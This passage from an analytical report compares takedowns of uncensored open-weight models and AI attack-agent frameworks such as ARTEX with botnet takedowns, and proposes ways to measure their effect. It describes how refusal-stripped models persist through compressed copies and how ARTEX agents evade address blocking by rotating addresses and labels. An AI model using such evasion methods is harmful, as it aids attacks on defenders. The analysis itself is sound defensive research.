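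In the Civitai case, thousands of model files survived the ban, but the proportion that survived can't be calculated without knowing how many models Civitai deleted. The case also doesn't show how many people kept using them. Civitai had promoted these models, for example with a leaderboard for people who made models of celebrities. Casual users might never have found the copies on Hugging Face, particularly those with disguised names, so the ban may still have reduced use substantially.

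Large language models are harder to preserve this way. Models of individual people are often small add-ons to an image generator, so a volunteer can store hundreds of them on a laptop. Few volunteers would keep several copies of Kimi K3, which takes up 1.56 TB. But to be effective, removal would have to happen quickly, before other users made smaller versions.

Deleting a model that no longer refuses harmful requests leaves in place the compressed versions that other users have made from it. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) finds that other users repackage each original model into compressed formats an average of 2.4 times and spread the results over separate accounts and sites, mainly Hugging Face and Ollama. One producer, huihui-ai, published 192 originals, which others turned into roughly 1,800 compressed versions, or about nine each.

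The same research suggests that a hosting site would probably deter more beginners by removing a model's compressed, ready-to-run versions than by removing the original. Programmers build more applications on models that have such versions than on models that don't. A skilled user can compress a model without much trouble, but a beginner may not know how.

### Networks of hijacked computers

Police and companies have much more experience acting against botnets. In some cases researchers measured the effect on crime as well as the number of servers seized.

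McColo was a California hosting company that hosted the control servers for several botnets, which together sent much of the world's spam. On 11 November 2008, after the journalist Brian Krebs presented evidence, the two networks that connected McColo to the internet cut it off. Worldwide spam fell by about two-thirds to three-quarters almost immediately. Google, which filtered email for many businesses, found that spam had returned to its old level by the second half of March 2009.

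Four days after the disconnection, McColo briefly regained a connection through another network, and the operators of the Rustock botnet used it to direct their machines to a new server. As a fallback, machines in another botnet, Srizbi, periodically tried new domain names generated by a formula. Srizbi's operators registered some of those names and regained control about two weeks after the disconnection.

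If the volume of spam fell by 70 per cent and then rose steadily back to normal over 18 weeks, even this temporary drop prevented about as much spam as was normally sent in six weeks.

In March 2011, Microsoft used a court order to seize the Rustock botnet's control servers at several American hosting companies at the same time. It also worked with authorities abroad to block domain names that the hijacked machines might try next. Worldwide spam fell by about a third. The number of infected addresses that Microsoft could see fell from about 1.6 million to about 700,000 in three months, and Rustock never returned.

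More recent actions have had mixed results. In June 2026 Operation Endgame, an international police operation, took down 106 servers and domains belonging to SocGholish, the network that spread fake software updates through hijacked websites. That figure, like the number of websites the Dutch police cleaned, does not show how many fewer people had their computers infected. Uren reports that earlier targets of the same operation recovered within months.

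One of the most detailed measurements of whether removals reduce harm comes from researchers led by Anh Vu at the University of Cambridge, who studied police action against websites that attack other sites for a fee. Customers need almost no skill. They pay and name a target, and the service floods it with traffic. Police seized dozens of these websites in December 2022. Over half came back under new names, typically within a day, but the new sites attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent for about six weeks at most. A second round of seizures in May 2023 had little measurable effect on attacks.

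| Action | Measured fall in harm | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| McColo disconnected, November 2008 | About 67 to 75 per cent of worldwide spam | About four months |
| Rustock's servers seized, March 2011 | About a third of worldwide spam | Rustock did not return |
| First seizure of attack-for-hire sites, December 2022 | 20 to 40 per cent of attacks | Six weeks at most |
| Bumblebee disrupted, May 2024 | Not reported | Active again by October |
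| SystemBC disrupted | Not reported | Within three months |
| DanaBot disrupted | Not reported | Within six months |
| SocGholish disrupted, June 2026 | Not reported | Not known |

### Which effects the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest that takedowns delay harm. Most of these criminal services stopped or shrank for weeks or months, and spam and attacks fell measurably during that time. Police can extend the delay by acting again, as they did in May 2025 against Bumblebee and another network, TrickBot.

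Permanent removal is possible but uncommon. It worked against Rustock because the operators had only one network and Microsoft blocked their ways of regaining it. None of the cases involving published code or weights came close to permanent removal. The English version of ARTEX replaced the original within a day, so the withdrawal hardly delayed anyone who could search GitHub.

There is also evidence that takedowns make crime harder, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. Uren cites research by the security company Proofpoint on criminals who bought Rhadamanthys, a program that steals passwords. After police disrupted it in November 2025, its customers had to spend time and effort fitting a replacement into their attacks. Proofpoint also found that such operations make criminals distrust each other, so some sellers become stricter about whom they sell to, probably turning away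 newcomers first.

The attack-for-hire sites provide the best evidence that takedowns can discourage unskilled users. Most of their old customers did not find the new sites, though they could have with a little effort. But there is no sign that ARTEX lost its unskilled users after its withdrawal. In *What is ARTEX?* (Glasser, 2026), Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian suggested that using it took little skill, and Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike added that it required Mandarin. Users have not needed Mandarin since the withdrawal, and by late November about 19 per cent of the consoles with a readable title were in English.

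### Where the comparison with agents fails

A botnet is valuable because of its thousands of hijacked machines, which may have taken months to collect. If police take control of them, the operator has to start again. By contrast, an ARTEX operator who loses a rented server can install a saved copy of the framework on another one, probably the same day. The valuable parts of the attack are the framework, the model and any stolen passwords, which are files the operator can keep elsewhere.

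Blocking addresses is also less effective against agents. The security company ReversingLabs examined 184 builds of ARTEX from 11 forks and found that the agents replaced blocked addresses within minutes. They also changed the label identifying their software with each burst of password guesses. Blocking an address might delay such an agent for less time than an analyst needs to add the address to a list. Blocking patterns of behaviour works for longer, because different forks share them. For example, a defender who blocks sign-in attempts made exactly one second apart can stop agents at previously unseen addresses, at least until somebody rewrites the code.

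The comparison holds better for services that many agents share. Disconnecting McColo had such a large effect because several botnets depended on that one company. Many ARTEX installations use DeepSeek's Flash models. If most of their operators reach those models through a few resellers, closing those resellers would interrupt many attacks on the same day.

If a reseller is closed, the operators could find another or run the weights themselves. Beginners would find running the weights hard, so closing a reseller might deter them more than removing ARTEX did. This is a prediction from how the agents work, and nobody appears to have measured how closing a reseller affects attacks.

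### Data that would settle the matter

CyberStrikeAI offers a chance to make a fair comparison, because Shadowserver was counting it and 14 other frameworks before ThreatBook withdrew it. A simple before-and-after count would mislead, since the use of attack agents is rising generally. The Swiss cybersecurity agency said in November that the number of agents accessible through the internet had almost doubled since October. Researchers should therefore compare CyberStrikeAI's growth with that of frameworks whose authors left them online:

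relative change = (CyberStrikeAI after ÷ before) ÷ (other frameworks after ÷ before)

For example, if CyberStrikeAI went from 500 installations to 600 while installations of the other frameworks doubled, the relative change would be 1.2 ÷ 2, or 0.6, which means 40 per cent fewer installations than expected. The comparison would still be imperfect, because some CyberStrikeAI users would switch to the other frameworks and make the withdrawal look more effective than it was.

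The researchers would also need several months of data. In one week of November, the number of exposed installations of PentAGI, another framework, fell from over 400 to below 200, and the number for PentestCode tripled in one day. If either change had followed a withdrawal, the researchers could easily have mistaken it for an effect of the withdrawal.

The number of installations is only an indirect measure of harm. Companies that investigate break-ins could record which framework and model the attacker used, how the attacker accessed the model, and how much damage followed. If they pooled these records each week, without naming the victims, researchers could see whether a takedown reduced the number of successful attacks or only changed which tools attackers used.

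Account suspensions would be easier to study. Shadowserver already knows the addresses of thousands of exposed consoles. It could report a random half of the suspicious ones to their hosting companies immediately and the other half two weeks later. Researchers could then compare how many attacks came from each group, and look for signs that the same operators had reappeared elsewhere, such as reused configuration files. Where there was evidence of an attack in progress, delay would be wrong, and Shadowserver would have to report the console at once. For the rest, choosing the order at random would do little harm if the hosts could not investigate every report on the same day anyway.

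Before a hosting site removes model weights, it should record how many models it will remove and how often people download them. Researchers could then search other sites for copies, including compressed and renamed versions, after a week, a month and a year, and add up their downloads. They could not count private copies, so the figures would show how much a removal hinders people who look for a model on public sites, but not whether it hinders a group that has already saved one.
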